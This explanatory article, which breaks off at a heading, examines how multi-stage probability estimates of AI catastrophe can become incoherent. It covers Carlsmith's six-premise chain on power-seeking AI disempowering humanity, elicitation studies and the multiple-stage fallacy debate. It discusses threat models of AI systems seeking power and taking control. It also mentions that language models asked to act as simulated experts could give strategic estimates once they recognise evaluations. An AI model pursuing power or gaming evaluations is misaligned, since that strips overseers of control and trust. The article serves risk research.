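# Incoherent conditional probabilities in multi-stage estimates of AI catastrophe

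## How a chain of stages becomes one probability

People who think advanced AI could destroy humanity, or permanently take control away from it, often estimate the probability. Usually they make a direct estimate, which is a single judgment of how likely the final outcome is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates probabilities like that is "really just making a wild guess".

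To make a stage-wise estimate, the estimator splits the path to disaster into a sequence of events, called stages or premises, judges how likely each stage is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. This lets a critic find the stage where the disagreement lies. But it also gives the estimator many numbers about the same few events, and if the estimator adds another opinion, such as a gut feeling about the final outcome, the numbers may contradict each other. Probability theorists call a set of judgments incoherent when no single probability distribution can satisfy all of them.

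### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B assuming that A happens, so it depends only on futures in which A happens. Let A be "someone builds a certain kind of AI system by 2070" and B be "a system of that kind escapes human control by 2070". A person can think B is unlikely overall, because perhaps nobody will build such a system, and still think B is quite likely if somebody does.

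Suppose P(A) = 0.5 and P(B|A) = 0.4. Out of 100 equally likely futures, A happens in 50, and B also happens in 40% of those 50, which is 20. So the probability that both happen is 20 in 100, or 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

The chain rule extends this to any number of stages. *Belief Networks*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's 2023 textbook on artificial intelligence, states it in general form. For stages A₁ to Aₙ it is:

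$$P(A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_{n-1})$$

The probability that every stage happens is the product of each stage's probability given that all the earlier ones happen. This is exact however strongly the stages depend on each other, provided each factor is conditional on everything before it. If the person in the example thinks B has a 0.1 chance without A, then B's overall probability is 0.25. Multiplying A's 0.5 by that figure would give 0.125 instead of the correct 0.2.

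### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known stage-wise estimate of AI catastrophe comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers one route to disaster by 2070, through what he calls APS systems. These systems are advanced (A), meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer great power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans (P), and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans (S, for strategically aware). Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

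| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far | Chance that this is the first premise to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
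| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The last product is 5.14% before rounding, and Carlsmith reports it as about 5%.

Some of his reasons show how the conditioning affects his estimates. He gives premise 4 a fairly high 65% because, if premises 2 and 3 hold, people are probably building dangerous systems that somebody will be tempted to use. He doesn't go higher mainly because he expects warning shots, smaller failures that would prompt a response before the damage reached a trillion dollars. At premise 5 he supposes that the warnings have not been enough, but he still gives it only 40% because that much damage, roughly six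 Hurricane Katrinas, is a long way from the end of human control. He says he has not thought very much about premise 6.

He asked readers to treat these estimates as tentative. Using low-end and high-end values for the same six probabilities, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

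Carlsmith's 2021 figures are also out of date. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not publish new numbers for the six premises. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave that estimate directly, with no target year and no stages, so readers cannot infer from it which of the six numbers he would now change. The 2021 chain remains useful because it is complete and public, and because superforecasters, generalists selected for strong records in forecasting tournaments, later estimated probabilities for the same premises.

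### Why a bare chain cannot be incoherent

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the standard definition of coherence. It defines a forecast as a list of probabilities for some events. The forecast is coherent if at least one probability measure (a way of spreading a total probability of 1 over everything that could happen) agrees with every number on the list. Similarly, a set of conditional probabilities is coherent if a single probability measure can reproduce them all.

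Carlsmith's six numbers pass, and so would any other six. The last column of the table shows why. Either premise 1 fails, or premise 1 holds and premise 2 fails, and so on down to the case where everything holds. These seven cases cover all the possibilities without overlapping. Their probabilities are never negative, and they add up to 100%: the six entries in the column plus the 5.1% for the whole path. So they form a proper distribution, and it gives back exactly the conditional probabilities that went in. Nothing in the construction depended on the particular values. A person who filled in the six slots by rolling dice would produce a coherent set of judgments, though a worthless one. (There is one exception. If a stage follows logically from the earlier ones, its conditional probability has to be 1, and if it contradicts them, 0. None of Carlsmith's premises is like that.)

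The underlying reason is that one conditional probability constrains the next very little. Poole and Mackworth explain this in the chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty* of an earlier edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. As long as the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is not 0 or 1, its probability given that evidence plus a further fact can be anything from 0 to 1. By their count, a complete description of n yes-or-no events needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, so six premises need 63. Carlsmith supplied six. The other 57 concern futures in which at least one premise fails, which the chain does not describe.

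Incoherence therefore needs a surplus judgment, a number about the same events that the chain did not require. The smallest example has three judgments:

- P(A) = 0.5
- P(B|A) = 0.4
- a direct estimate that A and B both happen: 0.1

Suppose someone estimates P(A) at 0.5, P(B|A) at 0.4, and P(A and B) directly at 0.1. Each number is reasonable by itself, and any two are consistent, but all three cannot be right because the first two imply that P(A and B) is 0.2. Raising P(A and B) to 0.2, lowering P(B|A) to 0.2, or lowering P(A) to 0.25 would each make them consistent, and the arithmetic does not show which estimate is wrong. With more stages and more estimates, there are more ways for an inconsistency to arise and more numbers that could be the mistake.

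A surplus judgment can be a direct estimate of the end, but it can also be a marginal probability, meaning the overall probability of a later stage with nothing supposed. If P(A) = 0.5 and P(B|A) = 0.4, then B happens in at least 20 of the 100 futures and at most 70 (the same 20, plus all 50 without A). An estimate of P(B) = 0.3 is therefore coherent with the first two, but 0.15 is not. A reverse conditional, the probability of the earlier stage given the later one, can be incoherent in the same way. Here P(A|B) must be at least 20/70, or about 0.29. If a person has also said that P(B) = 0.4, then P(A|B) must be exactly 0.5.

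A second decomposition of the same path is also surplus, and Carlsmith's report contains a small example. To check whether the number of premises was biasing him, he added a version with only three: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and deployed dangerous systems then disempower humanity on the scale of an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.55%.

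The 35% is consistent with the longer version. Carlsmith lowered it from 40% because the short version no longer supposes strong incentives, and the six-premise numbers already imply at least 80% × 40% = 32%. The 20% is too low, because any future in which all six premises hold is also one in which the three hold. The short version therefore cannot be less probable than the long one, but its product is 4.55%, against 5.14% for the long version. With the first two numbers fixed, the third would have to be at least about 23%. The discrepancy between these round numbers is trivial, and Carlsmith reports both products as about 5%. But it shows how easily a second decomposition produces an inconsistency, even for someone who, as he says, was trying to keep his probabilities consistent.

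### One path and the whole risk

The product is the probability that all six premises hold, but catastrophe could also happen in other ways. Carlsmith gives examples that still involve power-seeking AI. Somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives, or deploy dangerous ones even though they don't look attractive, or systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. He therefore calls his product a lower bound and says he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of his report also describes the 5% as a lower bound.

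For someone who accepts the six numbers, the only coherent probability that all six premises will hold is their product, 5.14%. A direct estimate of the probability that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 can coherently be anything from 5.14% upward, because a catastrophe could also happen by other routes. An estimate of 7% implies about 1.9 percentage points of risk from those routes, which is close to what Carlsmith said. An estimate of 30% implies about 25 points, which may be hard to defend but is consistent with the chain, because the chain includes no estimate of the risk from other routes.

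An answer of 3%, however, would make the whole risk smaller than one of its parts. To illustrate incoherence, Predd and colleagues use the rule that the estimate for an event may not exceed the estimate for a broader event that includes it. The philosopher Christensen (1996) describes the same fault in a person who believes P more strongly than "P or Q". Here P is the six-premise path and Q is every other route.

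The product is a lower bound only given the six numbers. If Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 was too high, the true risk could be well under the 5% he calculated. Critics have argued the opposite, that multiplying many stages tends to give results that are too low. Both objections concern accuracy rather than coherence, since the probabilities in a chain can be badly wrong and still be consistent with one another.

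Probabilities can be incoherent only if one person holds them at the same time, about events with fixed meanings. Carlsmith changed his mind when he raised his estimate from 5% in 2021 to above 10% a year later. Amodei, who gives a range, and Yampolskiy, who gives 99.99%, disagree with each other and may be estimating different outcomes.

### What is wrong with being incoherent

Incoherence is traditionally explained in terms of betting. A person's probability for an event is treated as the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. Alan Hájek defines a Dutch book as a set of bets at prices that guarantee a net loss, and a person's probabilities are incoherent if someone can make such a book against them. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives one of the simplest examples. Someone who assigns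 a probability of 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its denial buys a ticket on each for a total of $1.02. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they are certain to lose two cents.

The three-judgment example takes one more step. The person with P(A) = 0.5, P(B|A) = 0.4 and a direct estimate of 0.1 for both should regard each of these trades as fair:

1. Buy, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if A and B both happen, with the money back if A does not happen.
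2. Buy, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays 40 cents if A happens.
3. Sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if A and B both happen.

| What happens | Trade 1 | Trade 2 | Trade 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +60 cents | +20 cents | −90 cents | −10 cents |
| A without B | −40 cents | +20 cents | +10 cents | −10 cents |
| No A | 0 | −20 cents | +10 cents | −10 cents |

The first two trades together amount to buying a ticket on "A and B" for 20 cents, and the third is a sale of the same ticket for 10 cents. The sure loss equals the gap between the implied probability and the stated one.

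Taken literally, this threat is weak, since nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will be destroyed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it also assumes a link between what people believe and the odds they would accept. But Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, gives the argument a reading that does not depend on money. She models incoherence on logical inconsistency, so that an incoherent person would accept as fair a set of bets that loses however one interprets the claims involved. The loss then comes from how the person's judgments fit together, whatever the facts about AI turn out to be. The person in the example has in effect given two answers, 0.2 and 0.1, to one question, and would not stand by at least one of their three numbers after seeing them together.

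## How stage probabilities are elicited

Carlsmith chose the premises and estimated their probabilities himself. Researchers who want other people's estimates have to run an elicitation, a structured procedure for having people state their beliefs as probabilities. They choose and define the stages, word the questions, collect first estimates, usually let respondents discuss them, and invite revisions. A mistake at any of these steps can make the answers incoherent, even if every respondent has a sensible view of AI.

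### Choosing and defining the stages

Whoever elicits the probabilities has to decide how finely to divide the path. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) discusses this choice for cyberattacks that use AI. Small steps are easier to estimate, because the expert has fewer things to consider, and they show where in the attack AI makes the most difference. But experts may imagine different mechanisms behind a small step, and the product of their estimates can then fail to match any possible scenario. If the question is broader, such as whether a state-backed group will get into a network, experts all estimate the same outcome even if they imagine different routes to it.

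Murray and colleagues at SaferAI generally stop dividing a risk into smaller steps once an expert can estimate each one. They also avoid steps that could fail for the same reason as an earlier one, because an expert might count that reason twice. This could happen in Carlsmith's chain, where someone who doubts that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems should give premise 2 a lower probability. Premise 4 assumes that premise 2 is true, so the doubt no longer counts there, but it is easy to mistakenly lower that probability too.

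Questions that share a label can also define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked AI experts about "warning shots" in two projects. In one, the event was AI systems cutting many people off from their money, the vote, the internet or free movement by 2030. The five experts who answered thought on average that this would make human extinction 1.9 times as likely. In the other, the event was a series of incidents in which AI killed large numbers of people or did great damage, and the concerned participants thought that this would make catastrophe less likely. The two groups of experts overlapped substantially. When a reader found the first result surprising, FRI suggested that the different definitions or the tiny samples might explain it. The answers are not incoherent, since they concern different events, but using both in one model as "the effect of a warning shot"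 would be a problem.

Carlsmith's premise 6 mixes fact with value. Whether AI systems permanently disempower humanity is a factual question, but whether that would drastically reduce the value of the future also depends on what the respondent thinks is worth having. Two people who expect the same events could answer 95% and 50%, and no evidence about AI would resolve their disagreement. In its conditional forecasting work, FRI avoided this problem by asking about extinction, which it defined as the world population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. That definition excludes a future in which billions of people survive without any power, so a direct estimate of extinction can be lower than the product of Carlsmith's six probabilities without contradicting it.

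### Wording the condition

Each question has to specify what the respondent should assume. In a typical question from Murray and colleagues, the expert imagines a language model that solves a certain programming task and easier ones more than nine times out of ten, but usually fails at harder ones. The expert also assumes a particular kind of attacker and target, and that the earlier steps of the attack have succeeded. The expert then estimates how likely a criminal group with full access to the model would be to develop a certain kind of malware.

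A respondent who has to keep all of that in mind may forget the earlier steps and give the current step's overall probability instead of its conditional one, such as 0.25 instead of 0.4 in the two-event example. Researchers cannot spot this mistake from the answer alone, because either number could be someone's honest conditional probability.

Even a respondent who remembers the condition may picture a different world from the one the researcher meant. One of FRI's questions supposed that by 2070 there would be no aligned AGI, meaning no AI system that was both broadly capable and, by several tests, safely in line with human intentions. Experts who were worried about AI thought on average that this would make extinction 1.5 times as likely, while superforecasters thought it would make extinction less likely, at 0.8 times their original estimate. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) suggest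 in *Conditional Trees* that the superforecasters may have reasoned that a world without aligned AGI is probably a world without any AGI, which the wording allows. If so, a researcher who put their answer into a chain after the stage "somebody builds AGI" would be using a probability for the wrong set of futures.

A condition can also push an estimate in both directions. A commenter on FRI's post about the study noted that a warning shot would be evidence that AI is dangerous, which should raise the estimated probability of extinction, but it might also frighten governments into acting, which should lower it. The conditional probability has to account for both effects. A respondent who considers only the evidence in one question and only the government response in another may well give inconsistent answers.

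### Estimating, discussing and revising under the IDEA protocol

Murray and colleagues collect their estimates with the IDEA protocol, a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates in more than one round. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the question and makes a first estimate alone. This consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them.
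2. The experts discuss their first estimates as a group. Superforecasters join in to probe their reasons.
3. Each expert can then change the first estimate in light of the discussion.
4. The researchers combine the second-round estimates.

The experts also get calibration exercises, advice on forecasting, and background material such as past incidents and base rates (how often similar things have happened before). For each parameter they usually answer for about five levels of AI capability. All the parameters are conditional on something:

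| Parameter | What the expert supposes |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers | The type of attack and the AI's capability |
| Attempts per attacker per year | The same |
| Probability that a step succeeds | The same, and that the earlier steps have succeeded |
| Damage from a successful attack | The same, and that the whole attack has succeeded |

The researchers multiply the step probabilities using the chain rule, then multiply the four quantities to get the expected yearly damage. To see how much AI adds, they first estimate baseline values without AI from past incidents and other statistics, and have an expert in the field review these estimates.

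Discussion helps experts correct misunderstandings, but it can also make previously consistent estimates inconsistent. Suppose a colleague persuades an expert that only very skilled attackers get past step 2, and the expert lowers the estimate for that step. Anyone who reaches step 3 is then more skilled than the expert had assumed, so the estimate for step 3 should probably go up. If the expert revises only the estimate for step 2, the two estimates rest on different assumptions about the attackers.

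The size of the task makes this harder to avoid. A risk model often has tens of parameters and can take an expert up to a month of part-time work to complete. Murray and colleagues keep the same experts throughout, because estimating one parameter helps with the others, and they spread out the rounds to prevent fatigue. But an expert's views may change during that month, leaving the early answers out of date unless the expert revises them.

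The arithmetic will not reveal the problem either, because the experts give one number for each slot in the model, and a chain of such numbers is always coherent. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities for the baseline model, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, in a field with many past attacks to compare against. They have tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks, though they think it would also work for loss of control over AI, where experts have much less evidence.

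Murray and colleagues combine the answers by running many simulations, each of which takes all its numbers from a single randomly chosen expert. This avoids multiplying one expert's estimate for the first step by another's estimate for the second, as happens when researchers combine a group's answers stage by stage. However, they do not model the link between the number of attackers and the probability of success, although more criminals would probably attempt an attack that was likely to succeed. If the two rise together, multiplying their separate averages underestimates the expected damage.

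### Conditional trees and the value of information

To find out which earlier events would be most informative about extinction, McCaslin and colleagues at FRI interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that estimate a lot. These events and the final outcome formed a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how the estimate changes if an event happens. Staff turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 precisely defined questions.

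Eight superforecasters then gave quick answers to all 75, at about a minute each, and later spent about 20 minutes on each of a selected set. (Seven had the official title, and the eighth had a comparable record.) Call extinction U and the event in a question c. The researchers asked for P(c) and P(U|c), and had already asked for P(U). From these they calculated the value of information, which is how much the forecaster expects to learn about U by finding out whether c happens:

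$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U|c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } c)\,D\big(P(U|\text{not } c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the answer would leave the estimate of U unchanged. McCaslin and colleagues divide the result by the value of a question that would settle U, because a forecaster who is already nearly certain has little left to learn. A score of 5% means that the question would remove 5% of the forecaster's uncertainty on average.

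The measure presupposes that the probabilities obey an identity:

$$P(U) = P(c)\,P(U|c) + P(\text{not } c)\,P(U|\text{not } c)$$

The probability of extinction (U) is the probability that it happens with event c plus the probability that it happens without c. One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance, gave AI systems shutting many people out of ordinary life by 2030 a 0.5% chance, and raised the extinction estimate to 10% if that event happened. The probability that both happen is therefore 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of the total extinction risk. The other half must come from futures without the event, so P(U|not c) is also about 0.05%. The extinction estimate would rise a hundredfold if the event happened and halve if it did not, which gives a very high score of 25%.

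If the same person had given the event a 2% chance, the probability of extinction through that event would have been 0.2%, twice the total risk of extinction. P(U|not c) would have to be negative to make up the difference. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often made this mistake at first. The survey checked that P(c)P(U|c) was smaller than P(U) and prompted forecasters once to revise their answers if it was not. If the revised answers still failed, the researchers contacted the forecaster afterwards to ask for another revision. One interviewee also gave incoherent probabilities for three events, which the researchers excluded when averaging how far events moved interviewees' estimates.

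As in the three-judgment example, the check cannot show which number was wrong. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) gives an example in which the starting estimate seems to have been too low. A person first estimates U at 10%, then thinks about a related event and finds that their conditional answers imply 13%. Molly, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, would not force such answers to agree. She argues that if thinking about an event changes somebody's mind, the event is informative.

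That is a reasonable way to discover what people believe, but it changes what the formula measures. Suppose the person says 13% whether or not the event happens, while the original 10% stays in the formula. Learning about the event would then be useless, yet the formula gives it a score of about 1.4% because the 10% and 13% contradict each other. That is higher than the superforecasters' average score for any of the popular platform questions in FRI's study.

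The main result of *Conditional Trees* is a comparison of its questions with the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The direction of this result is unsurprising, because McCaslin and colleagues picked most of their own questions for doing well in an earlier round of ratings but picked the platform questions for popularity. The size of the ratio depends heavily on the 25% score from one superforecaster. Based on the published averages, that score makes up over a third of the combined score of the seven interview questions for 2030, and without it the ratio would be closer to six than nine.

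Scores for the 2030 questions were also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.03 between the one-minute round and the 20-minute round two months later. Scores for later years were much steadier. Some of the change may come from how the questions were defined. For example, one superforecaster's score for a question about extinction-level pathogens fell from 43% to 1.2% after the staff finished writing the question.

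In a follow-up, McCaslin and colleagues used a format that prevents one kind of incoherence. They took four events and listed all 16 combinations of happening and not happening. Seven superforecasters gave a probability for each combination, with the total required to be 100%, and a probability of extinction if that combination occurred. They could see the overall extinction risk that their answers implied. The group's average was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey. Two people accounted for the rise, one going from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. They may have changed their minds because of events in the seven months or more between the two estimates, or because they worked through the combinations.

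### Asking two camps the same conditional questions

FRI also used conditional questions to look for the source of a disagreement. It had found in a 2022 forecasting tournament that AI experts and generalist forecasters gave very different estimates of the risk from AI, so in April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the 22 participants as generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger over the next century. They looked for questions whose answers would change their estimates, and FRI compared which questions mattered to each camp.

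FRI's measure for this kind of comparison, the value of discrimination, is the current disagreement between two people minus the disagreement they should expect to have once they know the answer to a question. Suppose a concerned expert gives some event a 50% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, or 20% overall. A sceptic gives the event a 10% chance, and puts the risk at 1% if it happens and zero otherwise, or 0.1% overall. They are now 19.9 percentage points apart. They will be 29 points apart if the event happens and 10 points apart if it doesn't. To weight the two cases, FRI uses a compromise between their probabilities for the event, the geometric mean of their odds, which here gives 25%. The expected gap is then 14.75 points, so the value of discrimination is 5.15 points, about a quarter of the current gap.

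All of that narrowing comes from their disagreement about the event. If the sceptic also gave it a 50% chance, the sceptic's overall risk would be 0.5%, the current gap would be 19.5 points, and the expected gap would be 19.5 points too. This follows from the identity above, since the average of a coherent person's possible future estimates equals the current estimate. In percentage points, then, a conditional question can be expected to narrow a gap only if the two sides disagree about how likely the event is. (FRI measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so its own scores do not follow this rule exactly.)

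The two camps were still more than 16 percentage points apart after weeks of argument and a shared set of conditional questions. The eight superforecasters in the conditional trees study had all taken part in the collaboration, and in July 2023 they still put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% on average. The experts in that study, whom FRI recruited from the collaboration's list of candidates, averaged about 17%.

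The collaboration did show that the two camps would watch for different things. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the less worried participants tended to value questions about concrete harm from AI, while the more worried ones cared more about advanced capabilities and whether developers had aligned AI with human intentions. The less worried group mostly regarded alignment as a technical problem like others people have solved. Molly thinks such studies are inherently limited, because people who disagree often divide up the possibilities differently, and a question that is critical for one may be redundant for another. She suggests having each person forecast on the other's tree.

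Definitions were a problem here too. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that one criterion in a question looked much harder to meet than the others. Two respondents who focus on different criteria may then seem to disagree about AI when they are estimating the probabilities of different events.

### Finding people who can answer

All these designs need respondents who understand both AI and the subject of the question. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, who thought that useful estimates require both kinds of knowledge and that people who have both are very rare. Superforecasters might replace such people for some questions, but the participants left open whether a generalist can estimate how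 much a given AI capability would help with one step of a cyberattack.

Language models are a cheaper option. Murray and colleagues gave a model five detailed profiles of cybersecurity experts, such as a specialist in simulated attacks, had it make estimates in each role, and averaged the answers. The results closely matched the trends and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts. In another test, they described the same AI systems by their scores on each of two similar benchmarks, and the model's estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. The model was fairly consistent, at least across those two descriptions, but its estimates could still be wrong.

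Some workshop participants were wary of simulated experts, but many wanted to see the idea tested because human experts are scarce. Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray and three others from SaferAI, find the simulated experts' agreement with human experts promising. But they note that the human groups disagreed with each other, so matching one of them is weak evidence of accuracy. They also see a circularity in using language models to estimate the danger of language models. As models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, their estimates could become biased or even strategic. Jackson and colleagues favour combining simulated experts with human oversight, partly because policymakers may not trust a number produced by a machine alone.

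Jackson and colleagues also warn about the number of parameters, because doubling it from five to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from ten to 45. Most modellers assume that parameters are independent, which is rarely justified, since an AI system good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Murray and colleagues partly address this problem by asking experts to assume the same level of capability at every step.

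Writing down a set of stages is much easier than getting people to estimate them. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI into four components:

- p₁, that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives within a given period
- p₂, that such AI, if it arrives, takes over the most important decisions
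- p₃, that its goals are then misaligned with human flourishing
- p₄, that an AI whose goals were aligned at first cannot correct them when circumstances change

The total covers two routes to disaster, one through p₃ and one through p₄:

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1\,p_2\,\big[\,p_3 + (1 - p_3)\,p_4\,\big]$$

As far as Growiec and Prettner know, nobody has elicited expert estimates of these four components, so they chose illustrative values that roughly reproduce the p(doom) figures well-known people have given. Setting all four to 50% gives 19%. Setting p₁ to 100%, p₂ and p₃ to 30%, and p₄ to 50% gives 20%. In the first case AI of this kind may never arrive, while in the second it certainly will but probably won't take over. A person's p(doom) alone is therefore not enough to tell which future they expect.

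## The charge that multiplying stages understates risk

Many critics think stage-wise estimates come out too low, whatever the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned of AI catastrophe, named this complaint in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016). He worries that people can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages, including things that then happen.

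### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style version of the argument, lists Silver's six hurdles: the early free-for-all, closer scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning of the field, the collection of delegates, and an endgame at the convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%.

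By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver had given him a 50% chance at each of the remaining two, which implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but traders on prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky points out that both remaining probabilities had to be high to match the market. He guesses 90% for the delegate stage and 80% for the convention stage (the Arbital version has them the other way round), and thinks either number would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had not seen the market price.

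Yudkowsky accepts that a low forecast in August 2015 may have been reasonable, but he objects to how Silver estimated the later stages. He thinks Silver was picturing the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates in 2016, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already beaten the field in several states. Yudkowsky calls this the main error, and adds that even people who know they should update on the earlier stages rarely update far enough. He also accuses people who multiply stages of ignoring alternative routes to the outcome and of giving probabilities too close to the middle of the scale. Each extra stage then lowers the product, which will tempt a motivated sceptic to add more.

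The Trump case is weaker evidence against multiplication than it looks. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: 'We basically got the Republican race wrong'* also quotes a direct estimate Silver made in late 2015, without any stages, that Trump's odds were above zero and "(considerably) less than 20 percent", which was too low as well. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to favour him. A forecaster who overlooked those rules would have underestimated his chances whether they multiplied six stages or estimated the odds directly.

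### Updating too little on the earlier stages

This error can matter a lot when the stages share a hidden common cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and nobody knows which. Each of six stages has a 90% chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 10% chance in a safe one, and within either world the stages are independent. Each stage considered alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying those six numbers gives 1.6%.

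The correct answer is the average of the two worlds:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^6) \approx 26.6\%$$

That is 17 times as high. The chain rule gives the same answer if each stage's probability is properly conditioned on the earlier stages. Once the first stage has happened, the chance of being in the dangerous world rises from 50% to 90%, so the second stage has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Once both stages have happened, the world is almost certainly the dangerous one.

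| Stage | Correct probability given the earlier stages | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 89.9% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 29.5% |
| 6 | 90.0% | 26.6% |

Someone who knows the rule but updates too little, giving 50% for the first stage and 70% for each of the others, gets 8.4%, still less than a third of the right answer. The six answers of 50% are coherent by themselves, as any chain of conditional probabilities is, but they become incoherent if the person also believes the story about the two worlds, which implies 82% for the second stage.

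In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), Nate Soares of MIRI argues that if the first one or two surprising stages on a list come true, some underlying cause is probably driving the whole series, and the theory behind the list has earned some trust. If somebody names six unlikely steps in advance and the first two happen, a listener should take the other four more seriously, even without understanding how the person knew. For AI, the underlying cause might be how hard it is to align advanced systems, or how badly governments and companies handle new dangers.

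In his replies, which appear alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith agreed with much of this. He suggested three factors that could link his premises: a fast and concentrated takeoff in AI capabilities, general incompetence in society's response, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. He had also been considering changing premise 5, because AI systems that can do a trillion dollars of damage may often be able to disempower everyone. But he didn't think everything was linked. For instance, he saw no obvious connection between how hard alignment turns out to be and the year advanced AI arrives.

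A 2023 post on LessWrong looked for such links in the probabilities that Carlsmith's reviewers gave his premises. The post converted each probability to log-odds, a scale that spreads out values near 0% and 100%, and calculated how strongly each pair of premises correlated across the reviewers. Most correlations were positive, so reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give others high probabilities too. The post suggests that a general outlook can explain this. For example, someone who expects sudden jumps in many areas may think both that alignment will be hard and that a misaligned system could take over quickly.

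The author wrote that readers should put almost no trust in the result. The analysis left out one anonymous reviewer and filled in some values for Soares, whose main estimate had only three stages. The significance test also wrongly assumed that the correlations were independent. The underlying answers were also imprecise, because Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked only for rough probabilities for imprecisely defined claims.

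Even a much better dataset of this kind would not show that any one reviewer updated too little. The reviewers were supposed to give conditional probabilities, and a pessimist and an optimist can both condition perfectly and still give answers that are positively correlated across premises. The correlation shows that outlooks differ. To show that a reviewer updated too little, a researcher would need more answers from that reviewer, such as a probability for premise 5 if premise 3 turned out to be false.

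### Timid numbers

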